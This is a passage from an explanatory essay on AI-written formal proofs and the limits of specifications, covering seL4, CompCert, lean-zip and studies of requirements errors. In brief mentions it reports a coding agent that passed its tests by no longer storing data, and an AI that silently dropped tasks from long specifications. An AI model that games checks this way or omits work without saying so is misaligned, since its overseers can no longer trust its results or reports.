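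- **The program is static**, meaning that it contains all its library code. Most installed programs instead load shared libraries when they start.
- **Linux and the processor behave as the model describes, and memory is fixed.** A processor fault or an error in the model could invalidate the guarantee in practice.

The guarantee also applies only to the entry points, so it doesn't cover library functions that no fuzz test calls.

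### Bugs found and the cost of proof

The proof work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to the Russian technology news site OpenNET (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude also wrote fixes. Where it changed a library, the theorem can hold only for the repaired version, so users get no protection until they install it.

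EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, along with the proofs for targets that needed no changes to the code. The figure of 239 is therefore a count of successes, not a success rate.

OpenNET puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, which is roughly 33 lines per instruction. By comparison, Georges Gonthier's 2005 formalisation of the four-colour theorem, a landmark in computer-checked mathematics, has about 60,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). One of Claude's proofs about a fuzz test can be ten times as long. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, because a proof about machine code contains many small, similar steps, but it shows why people could not have written these proofs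 by hand.

A proof in pure mathematics gives a better idea of how much computing is needed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, and the agents produced about six billion tokens (word fragments), or about 460 per line. The only human guidance was occasional instructions about what to work on next.

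The agents failed at first because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that mapped all the theorem statements and their dependencies and let many agents work in parallel. Nobody has to inspect the 29,500 intermediate theorems in the final proof, because the kernel accepted the proof and a comparator confirmed that the final statement matches the one in Mathlib.

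For smaller projects, AI mostly saves human time. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler that took about 96 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, whereas the well-known pre-AI verified systems took person-years. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a commercial project to verify critical parts of the Monad blockchain. The firm that did the work estimates that a proof that took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025 would take less than one with agents. The verification also found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed when it looked for them, so a proof can be worth the effort even when an AI system has already reviewed the code.

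### Where the specifications came from

Anthropic and Theorem needed little new human specification because the same requirement, not crashing, applies to nearly every program. Library developers had already chosen the entry points and written any assertions for reasons unrelated to proof. The model of RISC-V and Linux took work to build, but all the libraries share it.

However, the specification doesn't constrain what the library computes unless the fuzz test contains an assertion about the result. Without one, a document parser that read every number as zero would satisfy the theorem as long as it exited normally. Such mistakes are *logic bugs*, in which software breaks the often unwritten rules for how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. According to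 OpenNET, Claude came across some logic bugs during the proof work, but a no-crash theorem doesn't guarantee that it found them all.

Two smaller parts of the study went further, and both needed a description of correct behaviour. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard. The standard is written in prose, so the theorem depends on a faithful formal version of it. In the other, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows the behaviour of CPython, the program most people use to run Python. To test the match, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed those differences, because it compares the interpreter with a formal description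 of Python, not with CPython itself.

Existing code can also supply the specification. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, a tool takes Rocq code and generates a theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. An AI system then has to produce both the translation and the proof. Theorem Labs argues that this helps people oversee more work, because they can write one generator and apply it to many programs. The method suits tasks where the new program should behave like the old one. It also preserves the old program's mistakes, since the original code defines what counts as correct.

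Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, left still more to the AI system. Python has no precise written definition, so they had agents running Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then choose and prove theorems about it. A second agent had to approve each function. By November 2026 the agents had completed 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. They also filed 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. The project gives weaker assurance than the library study because the proofs are about the Lean copies, which only tests link to the original C code, and because no person decided what the functions should do.

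Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus (2026), of the verification firm Runtime Verification, draw this distinction in *The proof is in the spec* about a similar case, in which the head of Claude Code asked Opus 5.5 to formalise one of Anthropic's software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run does not yet show whether the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Their firm has an interest in this conclusion because it works in the field, but the library study supports it. Claude could prove a property of 123 libraries in a few weeks largely because nobody had to work out what each library was for. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people used to ask how to prove something about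 a program and now ask what they can prove about it.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind tried to prove that the messaging app Signal keeps messages secure, which required a specification of the application's purpose. One requirement was forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals a user's keys today cannot read yesterday's messages. Another was post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation becomes secure again some time after a theft. No existing fuzz test expresses these properties. People guided an AI agent in writing the specifications, and a team of other agents then worked on the proofs without human help.

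The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, though DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), gives the figure as "over three million". The proofs apply to machine code for 64-bit ARM processors, the kind in most phones, and the researchers did not modify Signal's library to make the proofs easier. The proofs cover a test program for one-to-one conversations, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). The specifications and the processor model, which belong to the trusted base, total about 26,000 lines.

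## Is the specification shorter and easier to check than the code?

For oversight, the comparison that matters is between the specification and the code. Comparisons with the proofs look good, but they count text that nobody was going to read anyway. DeepMind's Signal proofs contain about 250 lines for every line of specification and processor model that people have to trust. *Why Lean?* (2026), a developer's notes on the language, cites an estimate that 95% to 99% of a Lean project's proofs need no human review, and infers that review becomes 20 to 100 times more efficient.

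*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who reviews a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines of Rust or C++. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) calls it a misconception that specification documents are simpler than the code. Each view fits some programs. Code determines both what a program does and how it does it, while a specification can leave out the how. Nearly all the code in a sorting routine deals with how to sort, so its specification is very short. A program that calculates postage from a table of weights, zones and surcharges has almost no such code to leave out, and a full specification would have to repeat the table.

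For large systems, the best figures come from two projects that predate AI provers: the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler.

### Lines and months in seL4

A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that their kernel's C code behaves only as an abstract specification allows. The specification describes how programs must encode each request to the kernel and what the request does, but leaves out most of the data structures and algorithms. The team designed those in a prototype written in the language Haskell. A tool translated the prototype into a second, more detailed specification, and programmers rewrote the prototype by hand in C. The proof has two steps, showing that the detailed specification conforms to the abstract one and that the C code conforms to the detailed one.

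| Part of seL4 | Lines | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | about 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype, including design | 5,700 | about 2 person-years |
| Detailed specification, generated from the prototype | 13,000 | 3 person-months to set up the translator |
| C code | 8,700 | about 2 person-months |
| Proof | 200,000 | about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 |

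The abstract specification has a little over half as many lines as the C code. Klein and colleagues prefer to compare the two in the notation of their proof assistant, Isabelle, where the C code takes up 15,000 lines and the specification a third as many. They add that the specification's concepts are simpler and quicker to reason about. Reading the specification instead of the code therefore means reading about 44% to 67% fewer lines, depending on the comparison, which is a much smaller reduction than from 5,000 lines to 25.

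The effort figures are harder to interpret because they depend on whether work on the prototype counts towards the code. The specification took twice as long to write as the C code and is shorter, so each line took about three and a half times as long. But the C programmers were copying a finished design. If the two years of work on the prototype are included, a line of C took nearly four times as long as a line of specification. Klein and colleagues did not report how long it takes to check a specification, which is what premise 3 is about.

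The four months also produced only a first version. The first step of the proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one. About half of the changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. Specialists wrote the specification, and it was about half as long as the code. Yet according to 2009 slides from NICTA, the Australian research centre where the team worked, it had about 150 bugs, compared with about 160 in the C code.

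The proof exposed those bugs because they conflicted with something else in the project. As Klein and colleagues accept, the proof could not have exposed a specification that consistently described the wrong kernel. The seL4 project therefore also tests the specification to confirm that the kernel's interface is what the developers intended. The project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years. But such a defect is by definition a departure from the specification, so this record is little evidence that the specification is right.

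### What a reader of CompCert's guarantee has to check

CompCert translates a large subset of C, called Clight, into instructions for PowerPC processors. Leroy reports in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that it took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq (then called Coq). Of these, 14% define the compiler's algorithms, 10% specify the meaning of the languages involved, and 76% are proof. The specification is therefore shorter than the compiler, at about 4,200 lines to 5,900, but by a smaller margin than in seL4.

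The specification that matters to a user is shorter. CompCert works through eight intermediate languages, and the proofs for the separate steps join into one theorem that mentions only the source and target languages. In simplified notation, it has this form:

```text
For every source program S, compiled program C and behaviour B:
if   the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error,
and  S has behaviour B, which is not a crash or other undefined operation,
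then C has behaviour B
```

Nobody has to review the definitions of the intermediate languages to trust this statement. The definition of Clight takes 1,100 lines, although it also relies on shared definitions of memory and machine arithmetic.

The theorem is short because the phrase "S has behaviour B" stands for the whole definition of what a C program does. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, told the conference organisation ETAPS that defining C realistically was one of the project's first challenges. The C standard leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, and the CompCert team had to make them. Leroy thinks perhaps the most delicate remaining issue is whether the formal definition matches the standard and common programming practice. He suggests having experts review the definition, running it on test programs, and proving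 it equivalent to independently written definitions.

Leroy also points out that a compiler that reports an error for every program satisfies the theorem. Users would notice that immediately, but they might take longer to notice a compiler that rejected only a few unusual programs, which would also satisfy the theorem.

### How much time can AI save?

Suppose that specification takes a share *s* of the work on a project, and that AI makes all the rest *k* times faster. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes *s* for the specification and (1 − *s*)/*k* for everything else:

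```text
speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)
```

Klein and colleagues expected that a similar kernel, built and verified with the same methods, would take 8 person-years. Four months of specification is about 4% of that. Rounding up to 5% gives these results:

| AI speeds up the rest by | The whole project speeds up by | Specification's share of the remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 times | 34% |
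| 100 times | 16.8 times | 84% |
| any amount | less than 20 times | approaches 100% |

The ceiling depends heavily on what counts as specification. If the two years of work on the seL4 prototype went mainly into deciding how the kernel should behave, *s* is nearly 30% and the ceiling is about 3.5.

Large values of *k* are becoming realistic. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes one researcher with consumer AI subscriptions who directed a small group of agents for five weeks to produce application code, a verified compiler and a processor design that went to a chip manufacturer. No person reviewed the proofs. Hickey reserved human attention for the theorem statements, the designs and decisions about disputed points, which is roughly the work that *s* represents.

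The formula applies to a project of fixed size. If people use the time they save to build more software, the human work grows in proportion to the new behaviour they specify. If twenty engineers each spend 5% of their time on specifications, and AI did the rest of their work instantly, they could spend all their time on specifications and specify twenty times as much behaviour. To specify forty times as much, the company would need forty engineers. More computing power can produce more proofs, but it doesn't reduce the work of writing specifications.

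New code does not always need new specifications, however. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes an online-banking system whose code nobody inspected line by line. When the system grew from one-off to scheduled operations, the invariant that money is conserved and its proof carried over unchanged. This invariant is useful because an error in any operation might violate it. But it does not specify when a scheduled payment should go out, so somebody still has to. The study also found that once specifications grew past a few pages, the AI sometimes silently dropped whole tasks or sections.

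### Software that has no specification

Kernels and compilers may be unusually easy to specify. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds argues that some verification problems are difficult while others are merely expensive. Proving the compiler GCC correct would be extremely expensive, but CompCert, a verified C compiler, shows how to do it. Proving a web browser correct is difficult because nobody can formally define what a web browser is.

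According to Dodds, the most useful formal specifications tend to have five characteristics:

- **Mathematically clean.** Fairly simple mathematical ideas are enough to write them.
- **Easy to reason about.** People can use the specification to understand the system.
- **Encapsulated.** The system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there.
- **Broadly agreed upon.** Designers and users accept that the system should match it.
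- **Stable under change.** Small changes to the system leave it mostly intact.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (small kernels such as seL4) meet these criteria and are the best-known successes of formal verification. Dodds thinks they are a tiny and unrepresentative group. Other systems usually have too many partial descriptions, which contradict one another. A client of Galois might supply two slides, or 7,000 pages of requirements. When Galois finds that the system differs from the document, the client may reply that the difference doesn't matter, or that the feature changed six months ago. When Dodds asks whether a new specification should allow some behaviour, clients often say they have never considered it.

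His most detailed example is PDF, which proved hard to specify even though it has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. Users tend to blame the PDF reader when a document won't open, so every reader repairs faulty documents, each slightly differently. Galois could not classify most of the PDFs in a large collection as either good or bad. After several years of work with the PDF Association, the company had a formal specification that neither matched existing readers nor defined what they should do. A PDF reader is largely a parser, one of the kinds of program on Dodds's own list. Whether people agree on what a program should accept therefore seems to matter more than what kind of program it is.

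The problem also appears in ordinary web applications. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a version of RealWorld, a standard demonstration app modelled on the blogging site Medium. The developer wrote everything in Lean, a language designed for proof, but counted an implementation as correct if it passed RealWorld's official test suites, and proved only a few properties.

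Dodds expects that if proofs become easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. The AI results fit this prediction reasonably well. DeepMind chose a cryptographic protocol, and Anthropic covered 123 varied libraries by proving mainly that they don't crash. Making proofs easier to produce helps wherever a specification already exists or is easy to state, but someone still has to decide what a browser should do.

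### The case for specifying only part of a program

Benjamin Livshits argues in *The Specification Spectrum* that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Livshits also thinks a line of specification probably takes considerably more thought than a line of code. Programmers who write code by hand work out what they want as they go, but someone who writes the specification first has to do all that thinking in advance. The seL4 figures can support either side of this comparison, depending on how one counts the prototype.

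Livshits still sees a use for specifications. He recommends proofs for selected components, stricter types, and *property-based testing*, in which a tool checks a general property on thousands of random inputs. His own example shows how easily a property can be incomplete. It checks that a sorting function's output is in order, but not that the output is a rearrangement of the input.

Partial specifications can still be valuable. Dodds mentions the borrow checker, the part of the Rust compiler that rules out memory errors in every program written in Rust's safe subset. Programmers get this guarantee without writing a specification.

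ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a more specific case, a decompressor for the Zstandard format written in Lean. Part of the format relies on a table of states. Each state gives a symbol to output, a number of bits to read, and a base number to add to those bits to find the next state. The programmer stated four properties of the function that builds the table:

1. The table has the right size.
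2. Each symbol has as many states as its probability requires.
3. Every state leads only to states that exist.
4. For each symbol that can occur and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

A fast decoder depends on such facts, and in most programming languages they would appear only in comments, if at all. Several language models could prove all four in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, but they had to change some of the code to make the proof easier.

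The four properties do not fully determine the table. If someone shuffled the rows of a correct table, all four would still hold, but the decoder would produce wrong output. The programmer used the three sample tables in the Zstandard standard as ordinary tests, which would reveal the shuffling. Here a partial specification and a few tests each catch errors that the other would miss, and a person can review both without reading the code that builds the table.

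### How much does lean-zip's one-line theorem leave out?

The main theorem of lean-zip, the verified Lean version of zlib, is even easier to understand: decompressing compressed data returns the original. De Moura attributes its original one-gigabyte limit to the way the AI constructed the proof and says that a human engineer would probably have removed it. By June 2026, according to slides from Lean (2026), the theorem instead let the caller choose a limit on the size of the output. With shorter names, it looks like this:

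```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) (limit : Nat)
    (h : data.size ≤ limit) :
    decompress (compress data level) limit = .ok data
```

Here `level` is the compression setting, and `.ok data` means that decompression succeeds and returns `data`. The following program compresses nothing, and it satisfies the theorem:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data

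def decompress (data : ByteArray) (limit : Nat) : Except String ByteArray :=
  .ok data
```

Both functions return their input unchanged, so Lean can confirm the theorem just by expanding the definitions. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller or to be readable by any other program. It also doesn't restrict what `decompress` does with data that `compress` did not produce, such as a damaged file or one written by an attacker. Methods exist for detecting such weak specifications, but in this case a reader can see the weakness by considering what compression is for.

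De Moura reports that the AI-written library also passed zlib's existing test suite, which a program that compressed nothing could not do. The agents proved similar round-trip theorems for DEFLATE, the compression method inside zlib, and for the gzip file format, but these theorems have the same weakness on their own. Kirancodes says the proofs also cover other parts, including Huffman coding (which gives common symbols shorter codes) and checksums.

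Agents then made the library faster, with Lean checking the proof after each change. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation, although other libraries were faster still. Lorica describes the proof and the benchmark as separate checks. The benchmark has to measure output size as well as time, because a program that only copied its input would pass the round-trip proof and be very fast. In a similar case he mentions, a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed the tests.

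The theorem is short largely because it leaves out the definition of the DEFLATE format, which a complete specification would need. That definition has to cover which sequences of bytes are valid and what each one means. It can't just give the correct output for each input, because the same data can have many valid compressed forms. Senjak (2018) wrote such a definition in Coq because the published standard is hard to read and easy to misunderstand. No proof could establish that the definition was right, so Senjak tested it on the Canterbury Corpus, a standard collection of files for comparing compression programs. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* reports cases that the standard does not settle, found while writing a decompressor from the standard alone.

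Both bugs that kirancodes' AI agent found were outside the proofs. In one, the archive reader crashed on a 156-byte ZIP file that listed the size of its compressed data as several exabytes. The reader tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number. The `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the listed size with the size of the file. That check is as easy to state as the round-trip theorem, but nobody had written any specification for the archive reader.

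## How many software failures come from wrong requirements and not from wrong code?

If somebody had specified lean-zip's archive reader, trying to prove it correct would have exposed the crash. But a proof does not protect against a mistake in the specification. A formal specification is normally based on *requirements*, which are statements, usually in prose, of what software must do, and it can inherit their errors. The value of having humans write specifications for AI-written code and proofs therefore depends on how many failures come from wrong code and how many from wrong requirements.

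Many engineers believe that most serious software failures come from errors in the requirements. The figures behind this belief come from a few studies, most of them old, that define a requirements error in different ways.

### Where the usual figures come from

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) studied software errors with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, 87 from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, all found during integration and system testing. She traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process behind that mistake.

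In about half of these cases (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo), the software performed a required function incorrectly. In others it lacked a required operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, or it used a wrong value in a condition. The main human cause of all these faults was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. Faults in the interfaces between components came mostly from poor communication between teams. NASA (2013) describes a later review that similarly traced most of 130 root causes to inadequate understanding of "the requirements and design of a function or interface".

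Lutz's definition covers both a programmer's misunderstanding of a correct requirement and an analyst's failure to write the requirement down. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements.

Another common figure, 44%, comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Its booklet *Out of Control* analysed 34 incidents with industrial control systems. Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, gives the percentages, from which the number of incidents follows:

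| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44.1% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20.6% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 14.7% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 14.7% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 5.9% | 2 |

"Specification" here means the specification of the whole control system, including its hardware. Some of these errors arose because nobody had analysed the plant's hazards thoroughly enough, and others because nobody had considered how a control system failure would affect the specification. Brazendale warns that the sample is too small for statistically significant results. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the specification share would run from about 29% to 61%. The edition that people now cite, HSE's *Out of control* (2003), kept the 1995 analysis unchanged.

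The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) states that bugs, meaning code that fails to meet its specification, account for only a tiny proportion of the failures that developers cause, "3 percent in one study that focused on fatal accidents". It adds that errors in eliciting, recording and analysing requirements are by far the largest class of problems, but it cites no study for this and says only that software engineers know it well.

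The 3% comes from *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, and it is a share of deaths, not of software failures. MacKenzie counted about 1,100 deaths in computer-related accidents up to the end of 1992. He attributed over 90% of them to poor interaction between people and computers, 4% to physical faults, and 3%, or about 30 deaths, to software errors. Of those 30 people, 28 were soldiers who died in 1991 when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile because a rounding error had grown over time. The other 97% of deaths were not necessarily caused by wrong requirements.

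The committee said it found very little information on the most fundamental questions about dependability, partly because nobody systematically reports software failures. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had the same difficulty studying spacecraft accidents. In several of the official reports, investigators implicated the software but had never looked into how it was developed.

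Surveys have much larger samples, but they measure opinion. Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016) surveyed 228 companies in 10 countries in 2014 and 2015 for *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*. Respondents picked the five most critical problems in their experience from a list of 21 drawn from the research literature. The most common choice was incomplete or hidden requirements, picked by 109 of the 228. But all 21 options were problems with requirements, so the survey can't compare them with coding errors as a cause of failure. Méndez Fernández and colleagues also warn that the Standish Group's Chaos Report, a well-known source of figures on why software projects fail, has serious design flaws.

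### Requirements errors that a proof would catch

None of these percentages measures the share of failures that would remain after a proof. Suppose a requirement says that a valve must close when the pressure reaches 10 bar, but the programmer misunderstands it and writes code that closes the valve only above 10 bar. This is a requirements error by Lutz's definition. But if somebody else has formalised the requirement correctly, the code violates the specification at exactly 10 bar, and nobody can prove it correct. The error remains only if whoever wrote the specification misunderstood the requirement in the same way.

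A proof can also expose some missing requirements, because it has to cover every input. Suppose a specification requires a valve to close whenever the *actual* pressure reaches 10 bar, and nobody has considered sensor failure. The proof can't succeed, since the software receives only the sensor's reading. Somebody has to add a second sensor or write down the assumption that the sensor works, and a reviewer can then question that assumption. But if the specification mentions only the reading, the proof succeeds and sensor failure remains unaddressed. Lutz recommended formal specifications in addition to prose ones, along with explicit requirements for checking inputs and handling unexpected conditions.

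*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a NASA analysis by Prokop, shows how difficult it is to classify failures. It covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, 90% of them in aerospace. Prokop judged that additional code could have prevented 40% of the incidents, including those caused by missing requirements and unanticipated situations. Only 16% were traditional programming errors, such as simple slips or faults in the timing of concurrent tasks. None came from a compiler, programming language, development tool or operating system.

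Prokop calls several of the judgements subjective. She also hesitates to blame all the missing code on the requirements phase, because in practice engineers write requirements in far less detail than would be needed to prevent many of these errors. In 2007, for instance, F-22 fighters had a software error when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment. Prokop asks whether the requirements should have covered the crossing, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the error.

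The same incident can also be classified in different ways. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because a component reused from Ariane 4 converted a velocity to a number format too small to hold it. Prokop counts this as a programming error, while the National Research Council treats it as a component being reused in a way its specification did not cover. Both descriptions are accurate. An attempt to prove that the conversion could never overflow would have failed unless it assumed Ariane 4's lower velocities, in which case the proof would have been valid but would not have applied to Ariane 5.

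Formal verification might have prevented more than the 16% of failures that Prokop attributes to programming. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because one program supplied data in imperial units and another expected metric units. Prokop classifies this as a data error, but the interface document required metric units, so an attempt to prove that the first program followed the document would have failed.

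Proofs of a general property would have helped less. The software produced wrong output in 85% of the incidents and no output in the other 15%. A guarantee that the program never crashes, like those Claude proved for fuzz-test entry points, would have helped mainly with the 15%.

### Security vulnerabilities are mostly errors of code

The National Research Council made an exception for security. It wrote that the overwhelming majority of reported vulnerabilities are in the implementation, and that they are common because developers choose languages and libraries that allow them. Its example was Windows Server 2003, which had about half as many critical vulnerabilities as Windows 2000 over comparable periods. Microsoft attributed the improvement to fewer coding errors.

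Later counts support the Council's view. Many of these errors violate *memory safety*, the rule that a program uses only memory that belongs to it, and only until it releases that memory. In C and C++, the programmer is responsible for following this rule. Matt Miller of Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year were memory-safety errors. Google's Chromium project found the same share among 912 serious security bugs in its browser since 2015. About half of those memory-safety bugs involved using memory after the program had released it.

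A generic specification is enough to catch such errors. Dodds pointed out that nobody can formally specify what a web browser should do, but it is easy to require that the browser never use memory it has released.

The 70% is a share of known vulnerabilities, and developers have good tools for finding memory errors. Logic bugs are harder to detect automatically, so their true share is probably higher than in these counts. Developers can also avoid most memory errors without proofs by using a language such as Rust. Google reported that the memory-safety share of Android's vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024 as its developers wrote more new code in memory-safe languages. By 2024, about three-quarters of Android's vulnerabilities were of kinds that a specification of memory safety would not rule out.

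### How testing changes the proportions

Testing removes code errors more readily than requirements errors, because testers usually derive their tests from the same requirements the programmers used. Suppose a new program has 100 code errors and 10 requirements errors. If testing removes 95 of the code errors but only 2 of the requirements errors, 5 code errors and 8 requirements errors remain. Requirements errors now make up 62% of all errors, up from 9%, even though there are fewer of them.

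These numbers are invented, but the effect is relevant to most of the studies. The spacecraft errors were found only after programmers had tested the individual parts, and the aerospace and industrial incidents happened in systems that had passed all their tests. Donaldson similarly says that the number of bugs fuzzing finds depends partly on how thoroughly earlier fuzzing has cleaned up the system. Studies of carefully tested systems therefore understate how much a proof could do for new, untested code, and AI systems are producing a great deal of such code.

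Changes to finished software can also introduce code errors. The National Research Council cites a US Food and Drug Administration study of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Faulty software caused 242 of them, and in 192 of those cases (79%) developers had introduced the defect during maintenance. The figures don't separate coding mistakes from mistakes about what the change should do. But requiring developers to redo a proof of the program after every change would catch any new violation of the specification, including in parts of the program they didn't mean to affect.

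### Bugs in software that already had proofs

Researchers can measure what proofs leave behind more directly by looking for bugs in verified software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, did this for IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These research systems keep copies of data on several computers consistent even when messages arrive late or not at all. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results:

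- **Eleven were in the shim layer**, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system.
- **Three were in the specifications.** One specification, for example, did not require the system to carry out each client request exactly once.
- **Two were in the verification tools.**

Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the verified protocols, which are the hardest part of such systems to get right. All 16 bugs were in the trusted base. Only three were in the specifications, but many of the shim-layer bugs violated the proofs' assumptions about the outside world, such as how a network library behaves. They then built a tool to test these parts of the systems, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

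The CompCert compiler did better in a more demanding test. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement means at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers.

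Csmith found wrong-code errors in CompCert's front end, which had no proof at the time. It also revealed that the formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. This mistake did no harm because the assembler, which runs next, rejected the faulty instruction. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011 the researchers had used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in the study in which they could find no wrong-code errors.

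The Csmith comparison is the best evidence that proofs remove coding errors, because all the compilers were given the same kind of test. It somewhat favours CompCert, which optimises less aggressively than GCC and so has fewer opportunities for error. The result also suggests that CompCert's formal definition of C is sound, since Csmith compared CompCert's output with that of compilers written without that definition.

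The Wi-Fi attack called KRACK shows how much damage a single omission can do. When a laptop joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This "four-way handshake" confirms that both know the password and gives them a fresh key for encrypting data. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that the key stays secret and that both parties are who they claim to be. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the encryption in 2017, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, without contradicting either conclusion:

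1. The access point sends the third message. The laptop installs the key, sets its packet counter to zero and replies with the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message.
3. The access point receives no reply, so it sends the third message again.
4. The laptop installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter.

The laptop encrypts each packet by combining it with a mask that it computes from the key and the counter. After the reset, it reuses the same masks. An attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can work out its mask and use it to read the other packet that has the same mask.

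The theorem remains true because the attacker never learns the key, but it does not cover when or how often a device may install the key. The Wi-Fi standard did not rule out reinstallation either, so nearly every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some form of the attack. An implementation with a machine-checked proof that it followed the standard would have been vulnerable too. The fix was to add a short requirement that a device must not reinstall a key already in use.

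### What share of failures could proofs remove?

The table gives rough estimates for different kinds of software, assuming that the formal specification has the same gaps as the original requirements. The estimates therefore exclude any benefit from noticing a gap while writing the specification or attempting the proof.

| Kind of software | What proofs could remove | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|
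| Older C and C++ code exposed to attackers | About 70% of known serious vulnerabilities, from a generic specification alone | Fairly firm: two large companies report the same share |
| Compilers | Nearly all wrong output from the verified parts | Firm for CompCert, less so for other compilers |
| Distributed systems | Most protocol errors, but few errors at the boundary with the network and disk | Moderate: three research systems, with no count of what the proofs prevented |
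| Aerospace software | Between about 16% and 60% of serious incidents | Weak: 55 well-documented incidents and subjective categories |
| Industrial control systems | At most about 35% of incidents | Very weak: 34 incidents from before 1996, including hardware faults |
| Business and consumer applications | Unknown | The large survey records opinions and does not count failures |

The lower figure for aerospace is the share of incidents that Prokop attributes to traditional programming errors. The upper figure includes every incident that did not result from missing code, even those where an operator sent a wrong command, so the true share is probably well below it. The 35% for industrial control includes all 12 incidents that the HSE attributed to design and implementation or to later changes. Some of those probably came from hardware or from wrongly specified changes.

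The estimates for compilers and distributed systems also depend on people having written a detailed specification of what the program should do, while the estimate for C and C++ requires only that the program be memory-safe. There is no rough count of how many failures a perfect proof would have prevented in business applications, where the rules are often unwritten and known only to staff.

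## How can a proof succeed when the specification says too little?

Even when a requirement is right, whoever translates it into a formal language can lose part of it, and the proof checker can't detect the loss. The result is a *weak specification*, which a wrong implementation can satisfy. The extreme case is a *vacuous specification*, which constrains nothing, for example because its assumptions can never be true.

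### Three ways to weaken the sorting specification

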